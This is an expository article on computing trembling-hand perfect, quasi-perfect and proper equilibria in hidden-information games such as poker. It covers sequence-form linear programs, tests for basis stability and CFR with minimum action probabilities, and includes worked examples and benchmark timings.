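# Computing trembling-hand perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria in games with hidden information

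## What a Nash strategy leaves undecided, and what each refinement adds

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Trembling-hand refinements keep only the Nash equilibria that are limits of equilibria in which every player takes every action, even bad ones, with at least some small probability. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1975. Computer scientists took it up later, when programs for poker and similar games began to compute Nash strategies and play them against people, who make mistakes. Most of the computational work concerns two refinements, extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE) and quasi-perfect equilibrium (QPE). Their definitions are similar, but in some games no pair of strategies satisfies both.

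### Games with hidden information and the sequence form

An extensive-form game is a tree of moves. Every branching point belongs to a player or to chance, and every leaf gives each player a payoff. Hidden information is represented by information sets, which are groups of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. In poker, an information set contains all the positions in which the player holds the same cards and has seen the same betting, whatever the opponent holds. The player must choose moves with the same probabilities at every position in an information set. The methods described here all assume perfect recall, which means that no player forgets what they did or knew earlier. Most also assume two players and zero-sum payoffs, so that one player's gain is the other's loss.

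One could describe a strategy by listing complete plans, each with one action for every information set, and putting a probability on each plan. The list soon becomes far too long, since a player with two actions at each of d information sets has 2^d plans. The sequence form is a compact alternative. It has one number for each sequence of the player's own actions, namely the product of the probabilities of those actions. Take a player who first chooses between Out and In and, after In, chooses between G and B. With x for these numbers and ∅ for the empty sequence, the constraints are

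x(∅) = 1,  x(Out) + x(In) = x(∅),  x(In, G) + x(In, B) = x(In),

and no x may be negative. Every game of perfect recall has constraints of this linear kind, Fx = f with x ≥ 0. If the two players use x and y, the first player's expected payoff is xᵀAy, where the matrix A holds the leaf payoffs weighted by the chance moves. As Farina and Sandholm set out in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (2021), the Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game are then the solutions of

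max over x, min over y, of xᵀAy,

with x and y each subject to their own linear constraints. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel showed in the 1990s how to solve this problem with a linear program about as large as the game tree, and poker researchers went on to apply the method to trees with millions of positions.

A program recovers move probabilities from a sequence-form solution by division. The probability of G after In is x(In, G) / x(In). If x(In) = 0, this ratio is 0/0, so the solution doesn't specify how to play at that position, even though a program that reaches it still has to move.

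### What Nash play guarantees, and what it can give back

In a zero-sum game a Nash strategy guarantees the value of the game, the expected payoff that both sides can enforce. An opponent who departs from equilibrium cannot push the result below that value. Whether the Nash player then collects anything extra is another matter, as a small game of Farina and Sandholm's shows. Black moves first and chooses a, b or c. The move a ends the game. After b or c it is White's turn, but White cannot tell which of the two Black played, and answers l or r. White's payoffs are these, and Black's are the negatives:

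| White's strategy | Black plays a | Black plays b | Black plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| r | −1 | 5 | 5 |

The pair (a, l) is a Nash equilibrium. Against l, Black gets 1 from a, 0 from b and −1 from c, so a is best. White never moves when Black plays a, so neither answer changes White's payoff, and both guarantee White the value, −1. But if Black plays b by mistake, l earns White 0, while r would have earned 5. The strategy l is not sequentially rational, because that requires it to be optimal at every information set, including those that equilibrium play never reaches.

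For games without hidden information, the usual refinement is subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single position and does not split any information set. Here the positions after b and c lie in one information set, so the only subgame is the whole game, and every Nash equilibrium, including (a, l), is subgame perfect.

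Trembles settle the question. Suppose Black plays b and c with probability ε each. Together these moves add 5ε + 5ε = 10ε to White's payoff under r and 0 + ε = ε under l. White therefore strictly prefers r for every positive ε, and r remains White's strategy in the limit as ε goes to zero. In this game r is better whichever move White suspects. Usually the best answer depends on which position in the information set is the true one, and trembles then also assign a probability to each position. *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, by Hillas and Kohlberg, explains how David Kreps and Robert Wilson used this to define sequential equilibrium, which is a strategy together with beliefs that are limits of such probabilities.

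The problem also arises outside textbook game trees. *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2006) describes a game called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles 52 cards. Player I may end the game at once, or may offer Player II $1,000 for saying correctly whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player II should say no. But when Miltersen and Sørensen ran the linear program of Koller and colleagues in the software package Gambit, it returned an equilibrium in which Player II says yes with certainty. Saying yes wins about $19 on average, while saying no wins about $981. The strategy is still part of a Nash equilibrium because a rational Player I never makes the offer. Koller and Avi Pfeffer had noticed the same weakness in 1997. In a passage quoted in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007), they imagine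 a player who is sure of winning $1 when the opponent blunders, making it possible to win $10,000. An "optimal" strategy may still take only the $1.

Plain Nash play can still be very strong. Libratus, the program that beat top specialist professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, approximated a Nash equilibrium without any refinement, as Farina, Gatti and Sandholm note in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* (2018). Such a program can miss additional profit from an opponent's errors, because the equilibrium conditions put no weight on positions that only an error can produce.

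### Why removing dominated strategies is not enough

A simpler approach than trembles is to ban weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy does at least as well against everything the opponent might do, and strictly better against something. In the game of Black and White, r weakly dominates l, and in Guess-the-Ace, "no" dominates "yes", so the ban would fix the problem in both games.

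Miltersen and Sørensen show that excluding dominated strategies no longer works if the game has one extra move. After Player II's guess, Player I may now give Player II another $1,000. If Player I would do so only after hearing "yes", then "yes" is worth about $1,019 to Player II and "no" still about $981, so "yes" is no longer dominated and the absurd equilibrium remains. Sequential rationality does rule it out, because a Player I who cares about money will never give the second gift, so Player II should not expect it. Similarly, Farina and colleagues observe that very few poker strategies are dominated, because the opponent can nearly always make some later mistake that would justify a bad move now.

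A sequentially rational strategy can still choose a weakly dominated action. Miltersen and Sørensen found an example in a three-card poker game with an ace, a king and a queen, in which each player may bet, call, fold or raise once. In the equilibrium that Gambit computed, Player I checks with the ace, and Player II, holding the queen, bluffs with probability 1/3. Player I then only calls, despite certainly having the best hand. This position occurs in equilibrium play, and the call is sequentially rational because a sensible Player II would fold to a raise, so raising earns nothing more. But raising weakly dominates calling, because Player II might call the raise by mistake. Player II has yet to make this mistake, whereas in Guess-the-Ace the mistake had already happened. Allowing for trembles handles both kinds of mistake. In this game, if Player II calls a raise with any positive probability,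 Player I strictly prefers to raise.

### EFPE and QPE defined

Extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE) and quasi-perfect equilibrium (QPE) both assume that every player trembles. They differ in that a player choosing an action takes their own later trembles into account under EFPE but not under QPE.

To make this exact, take a profile b of strategies (one for each player) in which every action has positive probability. Fix an information set I and an action a available there, and define two payoffs for the player who moves at I:

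- U(a) is the expected payoff if the player takes a at I and everyone, this player included, otherwise keeps to b.
- V(a) is the expected payoff if the player takes a at I and then makes the best possible choices at all of their own later information sets, while the opponents keep to b.

The profile b is ε-perfect if, at every information set, U(a) < U(a′) implies that b plays a with probability at most ε. An EFPE is a limit of ε-perfect profiles as ε goes to zero. Replacing U with V defines ε-quasi-perfect profiles and QPE in the same way. Etessami (2014) uses these definitions in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*; the form of the EFPE definition goes back to Roger Myerson. Eric van Damme introduced QPE in *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria* (1984). Every finite game of perfect recall has at least one equilibrium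 of each kind, and both kinds are sequentially rational.

Selten's definition of EFPE is equivalent and closer to how one is computed. Each action gets a positive minimum probability, and an EFPE is a limit of Nash equilibria of these perturbed games as the minimums shrink to zero. Farina and Gatti (2016), in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games*, express the version with a single minimum ε in sequence form as x(σa) ≥ ε·x(σ) for every sequence σ and every action a that can follow it. For QPE, Miltersen and Sørensen set minimums for whole sequences, with x(σ) ≥ ε^|σ|, where |σ| is the number of actions in σ. Limits of the resulting equilibria are always QPEs, but some QPEs may not arise this way. In zero-sum games, both sets of constraints lead to linear programs.

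The tree with Out and In separates the two concepts. Out has a payoff of 1. After In, the player chooses between G, with a payoff of 1, and B, with a payoff of 0. No opponent makes a decision. Ganzfried (2026) works through this example, which comes from Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. Write p for the probability of In and q for the probability of B after In. The expected payoff is 1 − pq. If both p and q must be at least ε, the payoff is highest at p = q = ε, because Out gives the same payoff as In followed by G without the risk of a slip to B. In the limit, the player chooses Out and would choose G after In, which is the only EFPE.

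For QPE, the player compares the first moves on the assumption that they will choose G later. Then V(Out) = V(In) = 1, so the definition does not restrict p. At the second move G is better than B, so q still goes to zero. Either first move, or any mixture of the two, belongs to a QPE as long as the player chooses G after In.

### Choosing between them

In that tree, QPE is just the more permissive of the two. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, recall that for generic payoffs, meaning all but an exceptional set, the EFPEs, the QPEs and the strategies of sequential equilibria coincide, so for most games the choice makes no difference. But the theorem is of little use here, because zero-sum payoffs are exceptional among all possible payoffs, and a card game with a handful of pot sizes has many tied payoffs.

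Mertens found a game in which no EFPE is a QPE, and Hillas and Kohlberg retell it as a vote. Two players want the same good decision and vote on which of them should make it. If they vote for the same person, that person decides. If each votes for the other, the good decision follows automatically, and if each votes for themselves, a coin toss picks the decider. Let s be the probability that I would get the decision wrong, t the probability that you would, and v the probability that you vote for yourself. If I vote for myself, the decision goes wrong with probability v(s + t)/2 + (1 − v)s. If I vote for you, it goes wrong with probability vt. The difference is v(s − t)/2 + (1 − v)s, which is positive whenever s is at least as large as t. So the more error-prone player strictly prefers to vote for the other, however small the trembles are. Hence in every EFPE at least one player votes for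 the other, even though voting for oneself and then deciding correctly weakly dominates that vote. In a QPE, each player treats their own error probability as zero, and so votes for themselves and decides correctly.

Unlike a QPE, an EFPE can therefore use weakly dominated strategies. Mertens (1995), in *Two examples of strategic equilibrium*, took this as a reason to prefer QPE, which he called "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself" (quoted in Blume and Meier).

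The voting game is one of common interest, so one may wonder whether any of this matters for zero-sum games. It does. Change the one-player tree so that after In an opponent moves first. The opponent can pass, which leads to the old choice between G (1) and B (0), or can blunder, which pays the first player 1.5. In followed by G now earns 1 or 1.5 and weakly dominates Out, which always earns 1. If the player slips to B with probability s and the opponent blunders with probability t, In earns

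1.5t + (1 − t)(1 − s) = 1 + t/2 − s(1 − t).

With small and equal trembles, s = t = ε, this is less than 1. The player therefore chooses Out in the resulting EFPE, which avoids the risk of their own mistakes but gives up the chance to profit from the opponent's. QPE sets s to zero in the comparison, so the player must choose In.

The formula also shows that the choice should depend on how s compares with t. A poker program reliably makes the move it has chosen, so its s is effectively zero, and an EFPE protects it against an error that will not happen. Farina and Sandholm go further with a one-sided QPE, in which only the human opponent trembles. For a robot whose gripper sometimes drops things, however, Out may well be the right move. Farina and Gatti argue for EFPE on these grounds, because physical agents do not fully control the execution of their moves. If the failure rate is known and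 does not vanish, the natural target is an equilibrium of the perturbed game at that fixed rate ξ, which their formulation can also compute.

Blume and Meier are not satisfied with either concept. They find it odd that a QPE lets the player in the original tree choose In, since mistakes are possible there and Out secures the same payoff immediately. Their own proposal, perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium, allows for the player's own mistakes but treats them as infinitely less likely than everyone else's. It selects Out for the original tree and In for the modified one, and it never uses a weakly dominated strategy. However, Ganzfried's table of refinements with polynomial-time algorithms for zero-sum games does not include it.

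QPE does not remove every unreasonable strategy either. In *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) describe Miltersen and Sørensen's "matching pennies on Christmas day". Player 1 secretly picks Heads or Tails and may also give Player 2 a dollar. Player 2 sees whether the dollar came, then guesses, and wins another dollar if the guess is right. Giving the dollar is plainly a mistake. In one QPE, Player 2 always guesses Heads after receiving it. This guess is justified if Player 1 is more likely to give the dollar by mistake with Heads than with Tails, and QPE does not restrict how likely different mistakes are relative to each other. Myerson's proper equilibrium does, by making worse mistakes far less likely than milder ones. If Player 2 guesses Heads after a gift, giving the dollar with Tails costs Player 1 less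 than giving it with Heads. The gift is then much more likely to come with Tails, so Player 2 should not guess Heads. Normal-form proper equilibrium applies this ranking to complete plans, and in the game's only such equilibrium Player 2 guesses at random after a gift.

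## Exact computation with trembling linear programs

With the tremble ε fixed, a perturbed zero-sum game is an ordinary linear program. But an EFPE or a QPE is a limit of solutions as ε goes to zero, so solving the program numerically at one ε is not enough to find it. The method that Farina, Gatti and Sandholm published in 2018 solves the program at a moderate ε, then checks algebraically whether the same form of solution stays optimal as ε shrinks to zero.

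### Putting the trembles into the program

Write F₁x = f₁ and F₂y = f₂ for the two players' sequence-form constraints. Against a fixed strategy x, the opponent solves a linear program of their own, minimizing xᵀAy. Linear programming duality turns this minimum into a maximum over new variables v, one for each of the opponent's constraints. The first player's whole problem then becomes

maximize f₂ᵀv  subject to  F₂ᵀv ≤ Aᵀx,  F₁x = f₁,  x ≥ 0.

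This program computes a plain Nash strategy. Adding trembles replaces the non-negativity constraints on x and y with stricter lower bounds, x(σa) ≥ ε·x(σ) for EFPE and x(σ) ≥ ε^|σ| for QPE.

Solvers prefer variables whose lower bound is zero, so one rewrites the program in terms of the excess x̃, the amount by which each weight exceeds its minimum. The tree with Out, In, G and B from the previous section shows what this does to ε. The constraint x(In, G) + x(In, B) = x(In) turns into

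QPE:  x̃(In, G) + x̃(In, B) = x̃(In) + ε − 2ε²

EFPE:  x̃(In, G) + x̃(In, B) = (1 − 2ε)·x̃(In) + (ε − 2ε²)·x̃(∅).

In the QPE version ε changes only a constant, but in the EFPE version it multiplies variables, because the minimum for G depends on how much weight In has. Farina and Gatti handle this in general with a matrix R(ε) that has ones on the diagonal and an entry −ε linking each action to the sequence before it, so that x̃ = R(ε)x. The inverse of R(ε) contains only polynomials in ε. The opponent's trembles enter in a similar way. For QPE they add a term to the objective, since the opponent must put some weight on every sequence, which changes the first player's expected payoff.

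| | ε in the constraint matrix | ε in the right-hand side | ε in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFPE | yes | no | no |
| QPE | no | yes | yes |

The position of ε affects how hard the program is to solve. The simplex method, the standard algorithm for these programs, repeatedly factorizes part of the constraint matrix, and very small entries in that part make the factorization inaccurate. As a rule of thumb, Farina and Sandholm therefore rank EFPE as the hardest and QPE as the next hardest. Their one-sided QPE is easier than both because ε appears only in its objective.

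### Why the bounds must shrink with depth

Farina and Sandholm use a small game to show that simplifying QPE by giving every sequence the same minimum ε can fail badly, even though every part of the tree still has positive probability.

The game is zero-sum, and the payoffs given are Player 1's. Player 1 first chooses between a, which ends the game with a payoff of 2, and b. After b, Player 2 chooses r or s. After r, Player 1 chooses between c, worth 1, and d, worth −2. After s, Player 1 chooses between p and q, both worth 0. If Player 1 plays b by mistake, Player 2 should choose s, because after r a rational Player 1 would choose c and Player 2 would lose 1.

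Now require every sequence to have weight at least ε. The sequences (b, c) and (b, d) need ε each, and their weights must add up to the weight of b, so b needs at least 2ε. The sequences (b, p) and (b, q) must add up to the same total and so do not raise it further. Player 1 prefers a and keeps b at exactly 2ε. That leaves ε each for c and d, and Player 1, having reached the position after r, plays each with probability 1/2. The move r is then worth (1 − 2)/2 = −1/2 to Player 1, so Player 2 prefers r to s. None of this depends on the size of ε. In the limit Player 1 plays the plainly bad move d half the time and Player 2 counts on it, which is not even subgame perfect. (Farina and Sandholm print 4ε as the probability of b. The bounds give 2ε, but the limit is the same.)

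With the QPE bounds, b has weight ε and the minimum for (b, d) is ε². Player 1 therefore plays d with probability ε²/ε = ε, which goes to zero as ε does, and Player 2 correctly chooses s. The minimum for a sequence must be small compared with the minimum for the shorter sequence it extends. Otherwise, the trembles determine how the player behaves after a mistake.

### Solving once at a very small ε

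A linear program with n independent equations has an optimal solution in which at most n variables are non-zero. The simplex method identifies such a solution by its basis, the set of n variables that may be non-zero. Solving the n equations for these variables gives their values. When ε changes slightly, the values change, but the same basis often remains optimal. A basis that is optimal for every sufficiently small positive ε is called a stable basis. Once an algorithm has found a stable basis, it can write the solution as a formula in ε and compute the exact limit as ε goes to zero.

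Polynomial-time algorithms have relied on the fact that any basis is stable if it is optimal at a small enough ε. Miltersen and Sørensen give a sufficient value for QPE,

ε* = ½ · n^(−n−1) · V^(−2n−1),

where V is the largest coefficient in the program. The reasoning is short. Whether a basis is optimal depends on the signs of certain polynomials in ε, and after clearing denominators their coefficients are integers no larger than 1/(2ε*). The first non-zero coefficient is at least 1 in size. At ε* or below, all later terms together are too small to outweigh it, so the sign at ε* is also the sign at every smaller ε. Farina and Gatti derive a similar value for EFPE.

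The value is too small to be practical. Farina and colleagues put it at about 10^−5883 for QPE in Leduc poker with five card ranks, a research game in which each player has one private card and both share a public one. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic cannot represent such a number, and exact fractions with thousands of digits make every step slow. Finding a QPE of this game took almost 28 minutes, compared with 0.37 seconds for a Nash equilibrium. For EFPE, where the tiny numbers appear in the constraint matrix, the same approach did not finish within six hours even with three ranks.

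Miltersen and Sørensen knew that this method was impractical and recommended a simplex method that keeps ε as a symbol. It compares polynomials by their lowest-order terms, which avoids computing with tiny numbers. In the 2018 tests, however, it was slower. It took 36 minutes on three-rank Leduc, while solving at the tiny ε took 37 seconds. Comparing polynomials makes each step slower, and a good starting basis is hard to find because it must be feasible for all small ε. The other solver could start from a Nash equilibrium.

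### Testing whether a basis is stable

The algorithm of Farina and colleagues avoids both problems. Its steps are:

1. Find a Nash equilibrium with a fast floating-point solver and use it as a starting point.
2. Solve the perturbed program at a moderate value, ε = 1/10, and record the optimal basis.
3. Test whether this basis is stable.
4. If it is not, halve ε and solve again, starting from the previous solution. If it is, take the limit of the solution as ε goes to zero.

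The loop must end, because any optimal basis passes the test once ε falls below the provably sufficient value. For QPE in five-rank Leduc, the loop could take about 19,500 halvings, but in the experiment it took eight, ending at ε = 1/2560.

To test whether a basis is stable, let B(ε) be the square matrix formed by the columns of its basic variables and b(ε) the right-hand side. The basis is optimal at a given ε if the values of the basic variables, B(ε)⁻¹b(ε), and the reduced costs are all non-negative. The reduced costs measure how much the objective would fall if one brought in a variable that is currently zero. These values and reduced costs form the basis's optimality certificate. Each entry is a ratio of polynomials in ε, and for small positive ε its sign is the sign of the first non-zero coefficient in its power series. The basis is stable if this coefficient is positive in every entry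 that is not identically zero.

Here is a constructed example, small enough to solve by hand:

maximize (10ε² − ε)·x₁  subject to  x₁ + x₂ = 1,  x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

The variable x₁ can represent a move that loses 1 if the opponent makes a single mistake and wins 10 after a double mistake. At ε = 1/6 its coefficient is 10/36 − 6/36 = 1/9, so the solver returns x₁ = 1. The basic variable is 1, which is feasible, and the reduced cost of x₂ is 10ε² − ε. This is positive at 1/6 but negative close to zero, because its first non-zero coefficient is −1, so the test rejects the basis. After one halving, at ε = 1/12, the coefficient of x₁ is 10/144 − 12/144 = −1/72, and the solver returns x₂ = 1. The reduced cost of x₁ is now ε − 10ε², whose first coefficient is +1, so the test accepts the basis. This basis is optimal for every ε up to 1/10, and the limit is x₂ = 1. Setting ε = 0 at the start would not have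 singled out this solution, because the objective is then zero and every choice is optimal.

Computing the coefficients is cheap. Write B(ε) = B₀ + εB₁ + ε²B₂ + …, expand b(ε) in the same way, and let X₀, X₁, X₂, … be the unknown coefficients of B(ε)⁻¹b(ε). Matching powers of ε gives

B₀X₀ = b₀,  B₀X₁ = b₁ − B₁X₀,  B₀X₂ = b₂ − B₁X₁ − B₂X₀,

and so on. Every system has the same matrix B₀ on the left, so a single factorization serves for all of them.

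In the published reviews of the paper by Farina and colleagues, one reviewer asked whether the first non-zero coefficient might come only at an exponentially high power of ε, in which case the test would not run in polynomial time. This cannot happen, because if the program has n rows and polynomials of degree at most m, an entry whose first 2nm + 1 derivatives vanish is zero everywhere. In practice, the implementation evaluates the entry at a random number instead, since a ratio of polynomials that is not identically zero is almost never zero at such a point.

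The reviewer also asked why the certificate should have a power series, since B₀ may have no inverse. When B₀ has no inverse, some entries of B(ε)⁻¹ grow without bound as ε shrinks to zero. The algorithm factors out a power of ε, which leaves a matrix with an inverse at zero, and obtains a Laurent series, a power series that may begin with negative powers. The sign rule still works. For example, 3/ε − 2 + ε is positive for small positive ε because its first coefficient is 3. This complication affects EFPE but not QPE, where the constraint matrix does not contain ε, so B is constant and every entry of the certificate is a polynomial.

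### How fast it is

Farina and colleagues compared the solvers, limiting each run to six hours. The two largest games were nine-rank Leduc poker, with 32,724 leaves, and four-rank Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, with 13,824 leaves but many more information sets. The times for their algorithm include solving the linear programs and running the stability tests.

| | Nash | QPE, 2018 algorithm | EFPE, 2018 algorithm | Older QPE and EFPE solvers |
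|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, nine ranks | 4.9 s | 52 s | 23 min | more than 6 h |
| Goofspiel, four ranks | 1.0 min | 3.4 min | 2.5 min | more than 6 h |

On nine-rank Leduc, a QPE took about 11 times as long to compute as a Nash equilibrium and an EFPE about 283 times as long, although the paper's text gives a factor of about 30. Nearly all of the 23 minutes went into solving linear programs in exact arithmetic, and the stability tests took only 28 seconds. In Goofspiel, EFPE was slightly faster than QPE, so the rule of thumb about the position of ε has exceptions.

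In 2021 Farina and Sandholm reimplemented the algorithm, replacing exact fractions in its slow part, the linear programs, with 1,000-digit floating-point numbers. They kept exact arithmetic only for the stability test, so the final answer was still exact. On nine-rank Leduc, finding a QPE strategy now took 6 to 7 seconds for each player, and finding an EFPE strategy took 13 to 15 seconds. Their hardest case was an endgame from Libratus's match against professionals, with a simplified set of bets and 21.6 million leaves. The solver found a QPE strategy for one player in about 12 minutes, but numerical instability stopped it from finding one for the other, and it found no EFPE strategy for either.

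### Recovering behavior at unreached positions

The last step, taking the limit, has a trap. A linear program returns sequence weights, and a player needs probabilities for moves. In the tree with Out and In, with each action forced to have probability at least ε, the EFPE program gives

x(In) = ε,  x(In, G) = ε − ε²,  x(In, B) = ε².

All three go to zero. Taking these limits before dividing gives 0/0 for the choice between G and B, which loses the information that the trembles were meant to supply. Dividing first gives (ε − ε²)/ε = 1 − ε for G and ε²/ε = ε for B, with limits 1 and 0.

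Miltersen and Sørensen stressed that one must take the limit of the move probabilities. But the EFPE procedure that Farina and Gatti published ten years later returns only the limits of the sequence weights, and the 2018 algorithm also ends with the limit of the program's solution. The 2018 algorithm's series for the solution contain enough information to compute the move probabilities, so an implementation should keep the series until it has divided each sequence's weight by the weight of the sequence before it. Ganzfried gives an explicit rule, which compares the lowest power of ε in the weight of the action's sequence with the lowest power in the weight of the sequence before it. If the first power is higher, the action's probability is zero. If the two are equal, the probability is the ratio of their coefficients, so 3ε² over 5ε² gives 3/5.

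### Trembles ranked by payoff

The programs so far set minimum weights without regard to how much each mistake lowers the player's payoff. Proper equilibrium requires worse mistakes to be much less likely. A linear program can enforce this without knowing the ranking of the mistakes in advance. For example, at an information set with three actions, it allows only mixtures of the six orderings of the weights 1, ε and ε², scaled to sum to one. A player who maximizes payoff within this set gives the largest weight to the best action and the smallest to the worst. With m actions there are m! orderings, but linear constraints with m² auxiliary variables can describe all their mixtures.

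Hansen and Lund (2021), in *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium*, put such sets into the sequence form. In a quasi-proper equilibrium, the actions at each information set are ranked on the assumption that the player will make no later mistakes, as in QPE. In zero-sum games, one can be found in polynomial time by solving a linear program.

Normal-form proper equilibrium is harder to compute because it ranks complete plans, and the number of plans grows exponentially. For zero-sum games, Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees*, found such an equilibrium in polynomial time by solving a sequence of linear programs. It was unknown whether anything similar was possible with general payoffs or more players until Zhang and colleagues settled the question in February 2026. They first showed that the standard approach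 of sorting all plans is intractable. When a player has d separate decisions and one possible mistake at each, their algorithm instead sorts only the d mistakes and gives the mildest probability ε, the next ε², and so on. Some distribution over complete plans has these probabilities and ranks all 2^d plans correctly, so the algorithm never has to list them. In a game tree, the algorithm ranks each sequence by the best payoff the player can still get while playing it.

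Computing a normal-form proper equilibrium of a game tree is therefore about as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. For two players with general payoffs, both problems are PPAD-complete, as are finding an EFPE and finding a QPE, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for any of them. For three or more players, Etessami proved that approximating an EFPE or a QPE is no harder than approximating a Nash equilibrium. The equivalence in difficulty between proper and Nash equilibria does not extend to games whose strategy sets are arbitrary polytopes, where Zhang and colleagues showed that finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard.

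The remaining version, extensive-form proper equilibrium, treats each information set as a separate agent and ranks its actions while holding everything else fixed, including the same player's later trembles. It is the payoff-ranked counterpart of EFPE, and it also selects Out in the tree with Out and In. Ganzfried has since proved that such an equilibrium can be computed exactly in polynomial time for two-player zero-sum games. The construction resembles Hansen and Lund's, but the small weights are proportional to the weight of the preceding sequence, just as EFPE bounds differ from QPE bounds. A player can then change an early choice without disturbing later behavior, which is the comparison the definition requires. Ganzfried credits ChatGPT with a substantial role in developing both the theorem and its proof. The algorithm solves its program once, at a provably sufficient ε, the step that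 made the first EFPE and QPE methods unusable on all but tiny games. Ganzfried leaves an efficient implementation to future work.

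## Approximate computation with regret minimization and other iterative methods

Linear programming becomes impractical well before games reach the size of full-scale poker. Even for a plain Nash equilibrium, Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, put the largest practical size at roughly 100 million positions. Each step of the solver takes a lot of computation, and the program may not fit in memory. Iterative methods instead pass over the game tree many times and improve both strategies a little on each pass. The time per pass usually grows only in proportion to the size of the tree, but the strategies reach an equilibrium only in the limit. Computing a refinement adds a second limit, because the trembles must also shrink to zero.

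### Regret and CFR

The regret for an action is the total amount by which a player would have done better so far by always choosing it. Regret matching plays each action with a probability proportional to its regret and ignores actions whose regret is negative. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, runs regret matching separately at every information set. It weights the regrets by the probability that chance and the opponent lead play to that point. Each player's average regret then goes to zero, and in a two-player zero-sum game the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. With more players or general payoffs, the average play approaches only the set of coarse correlated equilibria, a weaker concept, according to lecture slides from MIT. A faster variant, CFR+, resets negative regrets to zero after every iteration.

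The weighting also explains why plain CFR learns little about positions that follow an opponent's mistake. As the opponent stops making the mistake, the weight on those positions goes to zero, so their regrets hardly change and the strategy there stays roughly as it was in the early iterations.

### CFR with trembles

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2017), in *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*, keep the opponent's part of these weights above zero by giving every action a minimum probability p(a). Let τ be the remaining mass, 1 minus the sum of the minimums. The permitted mixtures form a smaller copy of the usual set of mixtures. At each of its corners, the player chooses one action as often as allowed and all others at their minimums. The algorithm applies regret matching to these corners. One iteration at an information set has three steps:

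1. Give each action its minimum and share τ in proportion to the regrets r(a), so that x(a) = p(a) + τ·r(a) / Σ r(b). If all regrets are zero, any permitted mixture will do.
2. Compute how much better each action would have done than the mixture, φ(a) = u(a) − Σ x(b)u(b), where u(a) is the payoff from a, weighted as in CFR.
3. Replace each regret r(a) with r(a) + τφ(a) + Σ p(b)φ(b), or with zero if this is negative.

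The sums run over all actions b at the information set. The last term in step 3 is the same for every action, so the update takes little more computation than in ordinary CFR+.

Take three actions with a minimum of ξ = 0.01 each and regrets (3, 1, 0). Then τ = 0.97, and the strategy is

(0.01 + 0.97·¾, 0.01 + 0.97·¼, 0.01) = (0.7375, 0.2525, 0.01).

Suppose the actions now have payoffs (1, 2, 3). The mixture's expected payoff is 1.2725, so φ = (−0.2725, 0.7275, 1.7275). The common term is 0.01 times the sum of these entries, or 0.021825, and the new regrets are (2.7575, 1.7275, 1.6975). The next strategy is about (0.443, 0.281, 0.276). Ordinary CFR+ would have produced regrets of (2.75, 1.75, 1.75), so the tremble barely affects learning at this information set. It matters for the opponent, who keeps learning how to respond to the third action even when that action's regret is zero.

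After T iterations, the first player's average regret in the perturbed game is at most

γ · N · √A / √T,

where γ is the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs, N the number of the player's information sets, and A the largest number of actions at any of them. Ordinary CFR has the same bound, because a set of mixtures with minimums has as many corners as there are actions. The two players' average regrets add up to a bound on how far their average strategies are from an equilibrium of the perturbed game. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many iterations.

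The minimum probabilities may differ between actions and between information sets, so the algorithm also covers agents with known failure rates. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) adapts the construction to re-solving part of a game during play.

The method approximates an EFPE rather than a QPE because a player's own later actions also have minimum probabilities. A 2013 tutorial by Todd Neller and Marc Lanctot had already suggested random mistakes in CFR, but it cited work on QPE, a mismatch that Farina and colleagues point out. Kroer and colleagues left an iterative method for QPE to future work because QPE's minimums apply to whole sequences and would probably need a different construction.

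### What the Leduc tests found

Farina and colleagues tested the algorithm on Leduc poker with three and five card ranks, giving all actions the same minimum probability ξ. They tried ξ = 0.1, 0.05, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001.

Their measure of refinement is the largest regret at any information set, assuming that play reaches it. The regret is what the player could gain by responding optimally from there on, with Bayes' rule giving the probability of each position in the set. In five-rank Leduc, this figure was about two orders of magnitude lower with trembles than with plain CFR+. In three-rank Leduc, it was more than one order of magnitude lower in the better perturbed runs than with plain CFR+.

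The best values of ξ were between 0.005 and 0.01. With ξ at 0.05 or 0.1, the forced mistakes kept the regret high. At an information set with three actions and ξ = 0.1, a player who knows the best move must still choose one of the other two 20% of the time. With ξ = 0.001, the strategies at rarely visited information sets took a long time to converge.

*Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2025) attributes this slowness to the weights. After d mistakes by the opponent, the weight can be as low as ξ^d, and the new regrets shrink with it. Suppose the early iterations left a bad action with a regret of 3, and the action earns 1 less than the current mixture. If play reaches the position with probability 0.01, each iteration removes about 0.01 from the regret, so clearing it takes about 300 iterations.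 With probability 0.001 it takes 3,000, and if the opponent must first make two mistakes, each with probability 0.001, it takes 3 million.

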